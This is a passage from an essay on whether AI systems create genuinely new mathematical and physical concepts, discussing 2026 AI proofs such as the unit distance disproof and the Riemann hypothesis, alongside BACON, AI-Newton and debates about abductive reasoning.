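The judge did about as well as the features when it could also see the proof, and better on curated lists, probably because it had information about which results people teach and survey. It doesn't seem to have relied on memorized papers, since in a similar test on research papers it did slightly better on those posted after its release than on older ones.

An AUROC of 0.78 means that, on average, 22% of the other theorems in the same branch outrank a main result. Only about 1.4% of the theorems are main results, so a system that kept every high-scoring theorem would still keep a great many ordinary lemmas.

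Gangloff also tested whether the features could pick out the real theorem from close variants, such as special cases and generalizations, which a language model had written and a prover had proved. The features ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, against 21% by chance. This test excluded features that depended on the surrounding text, because that text had often been written to lead up to the real theorem. Even this small gain came from learning how the language model wrote its variants. For instance, weights trained without any special cases usually ranked a special case above the real theorem. This is a serious weakness for conceptual work, where people often have to choose between definitions that look almost the same.

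The scores worked much less well for definitions. Mathlib's documentation lists 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main ones. The features known in advance reached only 0.61 and the judge 0.55, while weights learned from theorems were barely better than chance (0.52). Later use was the best predictor, at a still modest 0.68, so use must be only part of what people value in a definition. Gangloff also tried to predict which of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would be the most used two years later. Once use up to that date was known, the definitions' other features added nothing.

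This difference between theorems and definitions makes sense because a theorem comes with a proof, which shows how much work went into it and what it connects, but a definition's value lies mostly in theorems nobody has stated yet. Gangloff therefore suggests that a system keep a new definition provisionally, use it to try to state and prove theorems, and judge it by the results.

The logical induction criterion was shown to be valuable in much this way, but people had already listed what such a theory should achieve. Without such a list, a system would also have to judge which consequences of a definition matter.

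## Whether the AI proofs of 2026 contain new concepts

If a definition's value lies mostly in the theorems it leads to, proofs of hard theorems are a good place to look for valuable new definitions. In February 2026, AI had produced few such proofs. The mathematician Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, had just told a worried student that mathematics was quite safe, because he hadn't seen "any plausible example" of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports the exchange. It also describes First Proof, which Hairer and ten colleagues had released that month to test AI on ten questions from their own unpublished research. The best public models struggled with many of the questions.

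Lauren Williams, another member of the team, said that First Proof covered only the last stage of research, answering small and well-defined questions, because a model's attempts at the earlier stages would be much harder to evaluate. Those stages are finding a big question and developing a framework that breaks it into smaller ones.

AI systems have since gone far beyond that level:

| Date in 2026 | What AI systems did |
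|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture (OpenAI) |
| By August | Found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| August | Proved that over 67.25% of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros are simple and lie on the line Riemann predicted (Anthropic) |
| September | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow (OpenAI) |
| 6 October | Proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, among hundreds of other results (OpenAI) |
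| 26 October | Proved the local smoothing conjecture, disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions (OpenAI) |
| 20 November | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge (Anthropic) |

People had posed all of these problems, most of them decades earlier, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI can find good questions. But a proof often needs concepts that don't appear in the statement of the problem, such as the colours in the proof about dominoes on a chessboard.

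### A new idea in a borrowed framework

The clearest example of a new object comes from a much smaller result. In the spring, Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions by Mel Nathanson about sums (Gowers 2026, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*). They concern the totals you get by adding h members of a set of k whole numbers in every possible way, allowing repeats. Sets of the same size can give different numbers of distinct totals. Nathanson wanted to know how large the members of a set must be allowed to get for every possible number of totals to occur.

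For h = 2, Nathanson had used numbers up to about 2ᵏ. ChatGPT took 17 minutes to show that numbers of about the size of k² are enough, by substituting a more economical set that mathematicians already knew. For larger h, Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a method that also needed exponentially large numbers, because it used geometric series such as

0, 1, 4, 16, 64

These are useful because they produce a controlled number of coincidences. Five numbers give 70 sums of four, with repeats allowed, if no two sums are equal. The numbers 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 give only 67, because three pairs of sums are equal (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, and 16 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64 + 0 + 0 + 0). But each new number is four times the last, so the numbers soon become very large.

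ChatGPT's idea was to break the chain into pairs. It took numbers u₁, u₂, … with no short additive relations among them, and formed the set

0, u₁, u₂, …, 4u₁, 4u₂, …

Each pair still gives a coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0. There are about half as many coincidences as in a geometric series of the same length, which is enough for the proof. The members now grow only as a fixed power of k. The model found and proved this in less than an hour. Rajagopal would have been proud to find it after a week or two of thought, and wrote that "as far as I can tell, this idea is completely original".

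The sets seem to be new, but they are composed definitions, made from relation-free sets whose constructions go back to Singer in 1938 and to Bose and Chowla in 1963. Nathanson had already posed the problem, and Rajagopal had built the surrounding argument and then asked, through Gowers, whether smaller sets could imitate a geometric series. In terms of the steps in a deconfusion project, people supplied the desiderata and the model proposed a definition that met them. Gowers compared the result to a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis and noted that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

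This seems to be a fair counterexample to Hairer's remark for ideas, but it is a weaker one for concepts. Rajagopal used the new sets to work out an explicit bound, but mathematicians usually name a concept after it has helped with a second problem, and these sets are still called G and H.

### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart, and he gave a good arrangement, a square grid. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point (away from the edges) has 8 others at distance √5, 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid can turn any of these distances into 1. Going from 5 to 65 (5 × 13) to 1105 (5 × 13 × 17) adds one prime factor each time, and each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. It also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger.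 The number of neighbours therefore grows without limit as n increases, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better.

OpenAI's model disproved this by replacing the number system behind Erdős's grid with a sequence of others. We can treat the points of his grid as numbers a + bi, which belong to one of many systems called number fields. A field's degree is the number of dimensions needed to lay out its whole numbers as a grid. Erdős in effect added primes within a single field, while the model kept the primes fixed and used fields of ever higher degree. It then projected each high-dimensional grid onto the plane in a way that preserves the relevant distances.

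To see why this helps, take an example with invented figures, in which each step up multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours by 2. After f steps there are 1,000ᶠ points with 2ᶠ neighbours each, and 2ᶠ is about 1,000ᶠ raised to the power 0.1. The number of neighbours is then a fixed positive power of the number of points, and Erdős conjectured that this could not happen. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which the power is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed power above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture.

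The proof introduced no new kind of object. Mathematicians had constructed suitable sequences of fields decades earlier, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres, but nobody had applied them to this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains why the idea was easy to miss. Repeating Erdős's construction in any other fixed field gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but it seemed "very scary" and such attempts often fail.

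The nine disagreed about how much credit the idea deserves. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's, though nobody would have assembled them without the model's proof. Thomas Bloom thought the result taught mathematicians how much number theory has to offer discrete geometry, but noted that it brought no powerful new geometric tools. These views are compatible, because an idea can be original and still be within reach of anyone who looks in the right place.

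Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought that the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting to this, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea, and was relieved to learn the next day that it was a counterexample. He then suggested a way to put such judgments on a scale. Imagine giving an expert a sequence of hints, encoded in k bits, that is just sufficient to reconstruct a proof. An expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ sequences, so the difficulty of the proof is roughly

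2ᵏ + t

where t is the time the expert needs once the hints are available. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. All three use standard vocabulary, so they are short. Gowers guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related problem of Erdős's would have needed a much longer sequence. The scale is useful for detecting new concepts, because the hint book would have no short code for one and would have to spell it out. It is hard to apply fairly, though. Tsimerman warned that a finished proof always tempts people to call it obvious.

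### What other mathematicians took from it

Bloom and Sawin soon used the idea themselves, on Erdős's sum-product conjecture. For the set {1, 2, 3, 4}, adding pairs gives 7 different sums, and multiplying them gives 9 different products. For {1, 2, 4, 8}, there are 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős conjectured that for a large set, at least one of these counts must be close to the square of the set's size. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved this for real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, again using fields of increasing degree.

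Bloom and colleagues started from a known near-miss, formed by multiplying each member of a geometric progression by each member of a run of consecutive numbers. This fails among ordinary whole numbers because geometric progressions are too sparse. In a field of high degree, they could replace the progression with the far more plentiful *units*, which are whole numbers of the field whose reciprocals are also whole numbers of the field. They credit the OpenAI counterexample with inspiring them to reconsider such fields, but describe the main ideas of their proof as almost entirely human. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested one lemma, which replaced a harder result with a short argument.

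In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) added more examples, and *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) cited both disproofs in work on another question about how sets grow. People took up the idea quickly, but it was a piece of advice, to let the degree grow, rather than a definition.

An experiment by Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, gives some idea of how far away that advice was. Huang used a version of the model from April, which was older than either disproof, and turned off web search. The prompts stated that the sum-product conjecture was false, asked for a proof, and gave no hint about number fields. In seven of eight runs the model produced a correct proof, and in the eighth it pointed out the gap that remained. All seven proofs used fields of increasing degree. Two of them did without units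 and were unlike any published proof. They chose the field's whole numbers from a region defined by

|y₁|ᵖ + |y₂|ᵖ + … + |y_d|ᵖ ≤ Tᵖd

where the y's are the number's coordinates, d is the degree and p is small. Adding or multiplying two members of such a region gives a member of a similar, somewhat larger region, which keeps both counts under control.

A public model could therefore reach the central idea repeatedly once somebody told it which answer was correct, a valuable hint since most experts believed the opposite. The result supports Wood's view that the main obstacle was where people were looking. It also weakens the case that the idea required a rare creative leap, although a person who found two new proofs of a recent breakthrough would get plenty of credit.

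*Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, parodied the way people write about AI in its report of the human disproof, joking that the team had used "a thought-to-be-obsolete tool called thinking". It also made the serious point that humans are good at combining known concepts, but that the line between doing this and having new ideas is thin.

### The October manuscripts

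Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts the AI results up to August into counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, and new applications of known techniques. It accepts that choosing a direction and spotting an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, but finds no case in which an AI system had developed a substantial new conceptual framework. It predicts that this will change, probably soon.

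The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October are a harder test, because they include proofs of statements that people had spent decades trying to prove. One of these statements is the local smoothing conjecture. Waves can focus sharply at a single instant, and Christopher Sogge conjectured how much smoother a wave must look when averaged over a period of time. *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (Wang, 2026) explains how this result, combined with earlier theorems, also proves the Bochner–Riesz, restriction and Kakeya conjectures.

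Wang wrote the guide for specialists in the field who may never have seen quaternionic Monge–Ampère equations, which the proof relies on and geometers already studied. As with the unit distance problem, the proof used an existing mathematical tool in a field where it was new. The two subjects seem further apart here, though, and many experts had tried to prove this theorem directly.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), an early search for new concepts across the whole release, catalogues new mathematical "instruments" in the manuscripts. Its headings include established methods applied in new settings and auxiliary structures built for use within a proof. The auxiliary structures will be the most relevant to whether the proofs contain new concepts if mathematicians find uses for them elsewhere.

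Others have used the October results. According to *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), one person has used the quasi-Riemann theorem to prove facts about class numbers, and others have refined it. Two more people independently extended a bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication from complex numbers to all fields. But using a theorem doesn't require learning a concept from its proof. Extending or refining a theorem comes closer to requiring this, because it usually involves working through the proof.

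*Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* (2026) re-examines the arguments in OpenAI's release, which included a series of papers on the Penrose conjecture about black holes. The team had its own long-running programme on the conjecture. The paper credits the release with new ideas but criticises its mistakes, its confusing exposition and the uncertainty about what anyone should do next. It claims to clarify the direction OpenAI's proof was taking. If that is right, the model had a workable approach, and people had to turn it into something that others could follow.

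### The Riemann hypothesis

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said this problem was special because mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge and Claude's proof should therefore be the best evidence on whether AI proofs contain new concepts, but hardly anyone has read it. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independent checkers accepted all of it. Alpöge declined to publish the ordinary-language version, which is more than 250,000 pages long.

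Alpöge has given one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for *function fields*, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated. The polynomial (x − 3)² has the root 3 twice, and we can detect this because its derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero at 3. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method seemed to have no counterpart for the original hypothesis.

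Alpöge had found a simplified setting that combined two quite different ideas, one of them already new, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. Examining that setting led the pair to *theta lifts*, a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would play the role of one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or roughly a thousand lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

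Theta lifts are old, but a chain of them whose length grows with the problem seems to be new. Similarly, in the unit distance proof, the model let the degree of the field grow, although people usually keep it fixed. In both cases the AI system took a known operation into a range that experts would have found too unwieldy to explore. If other mathematicians find further uses for such chains, "multiplicity" for whole numbers could become a concept in its own right, which would be close to an explication. By Alpöge's account, a person chose the analogy that gave the chain its purpose, so the person and the AI system share the credit.

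A few days after the announcement, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had toyed with, while the new proof appeared to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also of Oxford, thought it too early to say how much of the new proof was theory-building and how much relied on existing techniques.

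Readers are making progress in understanding the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, several of which draw on large existing theories, such as the link between automorphic forms and Galois representations. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, lists the objects the proof constructs and the published results it uses. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, they will be able to compare the two proofs and see which concepts a person needed for the same theorem.

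Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed Claude's August theorem about the zeros of the zeta function by a different, more intuitive method, and then went further. In Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, Lamzouri compares the model to heavy machinery that pulls a treasure out of an archaeological site, and human mathematicians to the people who dig carefully to learn how it got there.

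### Whether a hard enough problem requires a new concept

One argument that the AI proofs contain new concepts doesn't require reading them. If a problem resisted every existing concept for decades, whoever solved it must have formed a new one, and AI systems have now solved many such problems. Mathematicians used to reason this way about each other. *The fall of the theorem economy*, which David Bessis wrote in the months after First Proof, argues that definitions are often the hard part of research. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, settled a classical conjecture with the help of a definition from an earlier paper, and he regards the definition as the greater achievement. The profession rewarded the theorem anyway, because solving a big conjecture was reliable evidence of a conceptual breakthrough.

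Bessis thinks AI has broken this link. Mathematicians typically read a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, so the literature must contain many solutions that nobody has put together. Bessis calls this stock "the Overhang" and expects it to be gigantic. Everyone who works on a problem can therefore fail to solve it even though existing concepts are enough. The unit distance problem fits this description well.

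The large number of solved problems doesn't show that the proofs contain new concepts. Daniel Litt points out in the *Remarks* that the best autonomous results have come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Suppose existing concepts are enough to solve a hundred of a thousand famous old problems. A system that can only combine existing concepts would solve those hundred in a few months. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because experts had singled it out in advance, but even Tao allowed that a new connection might be enough to prove it.

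A weaker version of the argument seems right. A proof of 17 million lines needs many definitions that build on one another, and Claude must have chosen them well enough to finish. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who cares most about definitions, as saying that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. A mathematician has to find a problem on which progress requires isolating a new concept. On that view, good concepts come from solving hard problems, and AI systems are now getting more experience of this than anyone.

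They may not be making good use of it. Litt, whom Bessis quotes on the First Proof answers, observed that human solvers often introduce useful objects and terms to capture what they are doing, while the models "usually just plow ahead". He was describing the models of early 2026, but complaints about the October manuscripts suggest that the problem lasted at least until the autumn. A proof can pass a checker even if its author hasn't identified the idea that made it work.

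Insisting on strict novelty may also be a mistake. Soon after forming the best concept of his career, Bessis discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. It was still valuable, because it solved a problem and other people built on it. By the same standard, whether anyone will want to reuse theta-lift chains matters more than whether they have a precedent.

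The strongest case for expecting more from AI comes from Gowers, who quickly revised his opinion. On 8 May he wrote that the models he worked with had been useful but had not yet produced game-changing ideas. Later that month, in the *Remarks*, he guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. After the results of October and November, that guess looks more accurate than Hairer's reassurance in February. But every problem on this year's list came with an exact statement to prove, and there is still no such statement for the question of what an agent is.

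## New quantities and laws in physics

Mathematicians can study any consistent definition, but a definition of mass is useless unless it matches how objects behave. A definition of "agent" similarly has to fit the machines and animals that people call agents. Programs that form physical concepts are therefore a closer comparison for alignment than programs that form mathematical ones.

### BACON

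From the late 1970s Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed BACON, a series of programs that look for laws in tables of numbers. The main rules are simple:

- If two quantities rise together, define their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, define their product.
- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row, propose that it is constant.

Each ratio or product becomes a new column, and the rules then apply to that column too. Repeating this can lead to Kepler's third law. The table gives the distance D from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and the period P, in years, for the six planets Kepler knew.

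| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

BACON rediscovers Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the Sun (D) and orbital period (P). D and P rise together, so the program defines the ratio D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

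Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a version of the BACON program with several levels of description found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law. At a fixed temperature, for example, the pressure of a gas times its volume is constant. This constant changes with temperature, so the program can treat its values as data and look for a pattern in them.

D³/P² is a composed definition because it can be written in terms of D and P. A later version, BACON.4, also formed terms that can't be written as formulas in the original columns. Suppose three wires carry 2, 3 and 5 amps when connected to one battery, and 4, 6 and 10 amps when connected to another. The table identifies the wires only by name. BACON.4 could give each wire its own number (2, 3 and 5) and find that the current from any battery is proportional to that number. Physicists call this property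 conductance. BACON found numbers for mass in a similar way.

The usual objection to BACON is that people had already chosen the relevant variables. One user wrote in the internet forum question *What were the criticisms of the BACON algorithm* that whoever gave the program the planets' distances already understood that distance mattered. An experiment in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* supports this objection. Fourteen people received the planetary data without being told what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. Kepler was looking for a relation between distance and period by 1596 but did not find this one until 1618. The subjects had modern algebra, but much of Kepler's difficulty must have come before the point where BACON starts.

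### AI-Newton

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious program, which has to work out for itself which quantities matter. It starts with positions, lengths and times, and has to define velocity, mass and energy before it can state laws about them. It works on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, in which the balls collide, swing, slide or orbit one another. For each experiment, it receives the objects, their arrangement, the settings that can vary, and noisy measurements.

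The system can add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power and take derivatives. It can define several kinds of concept:

| Kind of concept | Example | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Changing quantity | Velocity | For every ball, the rate at which its position changes |
| Total | Total momentum | The sum of mass times velocity over all the balls |
| Fixed property of an object | Mass | How far the ball stretches a standard spring when it hangs from it |
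| Universal constant | Gravity near the ground | The downward acceleration of a ball in free fall |

The definition of mass includes a procedure for measuring it. To use a ball's mass in a collision experiment, the system first has to hang the ball from the spring in another experiment. The concept therefore depends on measurements in the simulated world, which none of HR's definitions needed.

AI-Newton repeats the following steps:

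1. It picks an experiment and a few concepts, favouring those that have recently led to discoveries and those it has rarely tried. A time limit keeps it to simple experiments at first.
2. It searches for combinations that stay constant, or equal zero, within the measurement error.
3. It removes laws that follow from simpler ones.
4. It makes a new concept out of any conserved quantity, on the assumption that this will be useful elsewhere, and checks whether new laws hold in other experiments.

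If an established law fails in a new experiment, the system tries to repair it by adding a simple term. Energy came about in this way. In elastic collisions, the total of mv² (mass times velocity squared) stays constant. But if a ball is attached to a spring, mv² keeps changing. Take a 1 kg ball on a horizontal spring of stiffness k = 4, released from rest at a stretch of x = 0.5 metres:

| Stretch x | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
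|---|---|---|---|
| mv² | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| kx² | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In systems with springs, adding kx² to mv² restores the law of energy conservation. Textbooks halve both terms, and Fang and colleagues note that AI-Newton's version of energy therefore differs from the usual one by a factor of 2. Adding further terms for gravity led to a general law of energy conservation.

In runs of up to 1,200 trials, AI-Newton found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. The order of discovery varied considerably between runs, and AI-Newton still made the important discoveries when some experiments were removed at random.

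AI-Newton's language contains a good deal of physical knowledge, although Fang and colleagues say that the system had none to begin with. The system can take derivatives, so it gets instantaneous velocity in one step, an idea that took people a long time to develop. The built-in type "ball" specifies in advance which objects might share a property. Most importantly, the language has a ready-made form for fixed properties, and the idea that an object keeps the same number from one experiment to the next is a large part of the concept of mass. AI-Newton still had to find out which number, and which experiment would reveal it.

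The data also came from solving Newton's equations with only three types of force, so there were exact laws to find. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas, such as inertia and the principles of quantum mechanics, are hard to express purely in mathematics. They suggest adding natural language to the system.

### Accurate predictions without Newton's law

Neural networks don't need a language of this kind, so one that learned to predict orbits might come to use something like force on its own. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next position in each sequence of positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum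 is 1).

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the network already relied on something equivalent, it should have needed only a few examples. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. For comparison, they gave the same examples to a simple method that was also given the true masses, positions and velocities and just looked up the two most similar cases, and its predictions were good.

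To find out what law the network's answers did follow, they trained it on thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas:

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
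| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The test on our solar system did not require the network to know the planets' masses, which hardly affect their orbits around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions reveal which is heavier. The best formula for that network's forces was m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

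The same study's results on the board game Othello suggest an explanation. A network trained to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board usually allowed the same moves as the real one. Its training had rewarded it only for distinctions that affected the next move. Similarly, a network can predict orbits with rules of thumb that work only for orbits. Kepler's laws also predict orbits without using the concept of force, and the advantage of Newton's concept of force was that it also applied to tides and cannonballs.

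Vafa and colleagues point out that an earlier network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up the failure and argues that such built-in assumptions guide which model of the world a transformer learns. The failure is strong evidence that good prediction doesn't guarantee good concepts, but weaker evidence about current language models, which can propose a law in words and write code to test it.

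### Whether language models can find new premises

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack something more basic. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, borrows three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white and these beans came from it, these beans are white.
- *Induction* infers a rule from many cases. If every bean so far has been white, they probably all are.
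- *Abduction* proposes a case, or a new rule, to explain a surprising result. If there are white beans on the table, perhaps they came from that bag.

Zahavy thinks that models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't make the abductive jump to new premises. His main example is Einstein's theory of gravity. In Newton's physics, an object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to within about one part in a billion. This equality is why all objects fall at the same rate, but Newton's theory didn't explain it.

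In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor comes up to meet them all at once, so they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. If gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, inertial and gravitational mass have to be equal. Einstein could then draw further conclusions, for instance that gravity bends light, because a ray crossing the accelerating lift would seem to curve.

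According to Zahavy, induction couldn't have produced this premise, because Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. Deduction couldn't have produced it either, because deduction starts from premises. Zahavy concludes that Einstein found it by simulating bodily experience, which language models can't do. He suggests giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds to experiment in. He accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

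AI-Newton found the same coincidence. It could define mass by how far a hanging ball stretches a spring, which measures gravitational mass, or by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring, which measures inertial mass. It found that the two definitions gave equivalent numbers and kept only one. This made its theory simpler, but it discarded the agreement that Einstein had treated as a clue. Nothing in AI-Newton's search would lead it to look for the reason two such different measurements agree.

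Most replies to Zahavy deny that a jump requires anything like a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. In their account, Planck was reacting to a prediction of classical physics that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. Historians usually say instead that he had already found a formula that fitted new measurements, and introduced the energy units to derive it. Either way, no imagined sensation led Planck to the idea, so the example is a good one against Zahavy's claim about bodies.

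Balani and Panda's own theory is less convincing. They propose that a system can produce a new premise only if being wrong carries a physical penalty for it, and point out that a language model uses no more energy for a false answer than for a true one. But AI-Newton needed only a rule for rejecting failed hypotheses to discard the conservation of mv² when it failed a test, and its errors used no extra energy. Balani and Panda propose experiments that could refute their criterion but haven't run them.

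They also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum theory. This shows that the equations can be reached without imagining a falling observer. However, Feynman's starting point didn't exist in 1907, and he knew what the answer should be.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a case in which an AI model seems to have made a small jump. Given a diagram from research on the lasting traces of gravitational waves, the model proposed that the central mathematical structure was the same as one astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. The two fields share few useful search terms but use similar pictures. Farmer requires such a proposal to state exactly what corresponds to what, go beyond what the prompt supplied,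 and have a consequence that someone can check afterwards. One example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, but Farmer doesn't present it as evidence of a general ability. People had already developed both structures, so the model connected existing concepts rather than adding a new one.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to make part of the jump measurable. In their puzzles, a model must fill in a hidden set between a known input and a known output. In the simplest puzzle, the natural answer is a set with one element. But the puzzle requires an operation that moves at least one hidden element, undoes itself when repeated, and keeps the element linked to the input fixed. The set therefore needs at least three elements, the fixed one and two others that swap with each other. The puzzle allows at most three, so the answer must have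 exactly three.

Fourteen models gave 13,300 answers to puzzles with such constraints, and only one of those answers fell back on the natural one. On one set of puzzles, three of the models solved 159 out of 162. Models can evidently abandon a default when told what is wrong with it. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and they say that Einstein's leap also raises the question of how a model could propose these itself. This is like starting a deconfusion project with a complete list of desiderata.

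These replies seriously weaken the claim that abduction needs a body, but they don't show a model choosing its own premises. Some people who work on AI for mathematics share Zahavy's doubts. In May, François Charton of Axiom Math said that theory building was "completely out of reach right now", as quoted in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). In November, Gangloff cited Zahavy for the view that models haven't mastered the leap to new premises. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) agrees that Zahavy asked the right question but argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of inference can by itself explain where new mathematics comes from. A more direct test would use a model trained only on texts written before a discovery.

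### A physics result from 2026

Physicists have begun to make discoveries with language models. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes one that Andrew Strominger, Alfredo Guevara and David Skinner made with a version of ChatGPT. Earlier versions had not impressed Strominger because their answers sounded clever but didn't stand up to scrutiny.

OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons* explains a related result about gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. Physicists use numbers called amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. A standard argument implied that one class of amplitudes was always zero, but it assumes that the particles move in generic directions. The researchers showed that these amplitudes are not zero when the particles' momenta line up in a special way, and they derived explicit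 formulas for the amplitudes in that case.

Finding a hidden assumption in an accepted argument is useful conceptual work, much as the coin example revealed a gap in utility indifference. But gravitons, momenta and amplitudes were established concepts, so this result corrects what physicists believed about existing quantities and does not introduce a new one like mass.

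## What AI has contributed to alignment theory

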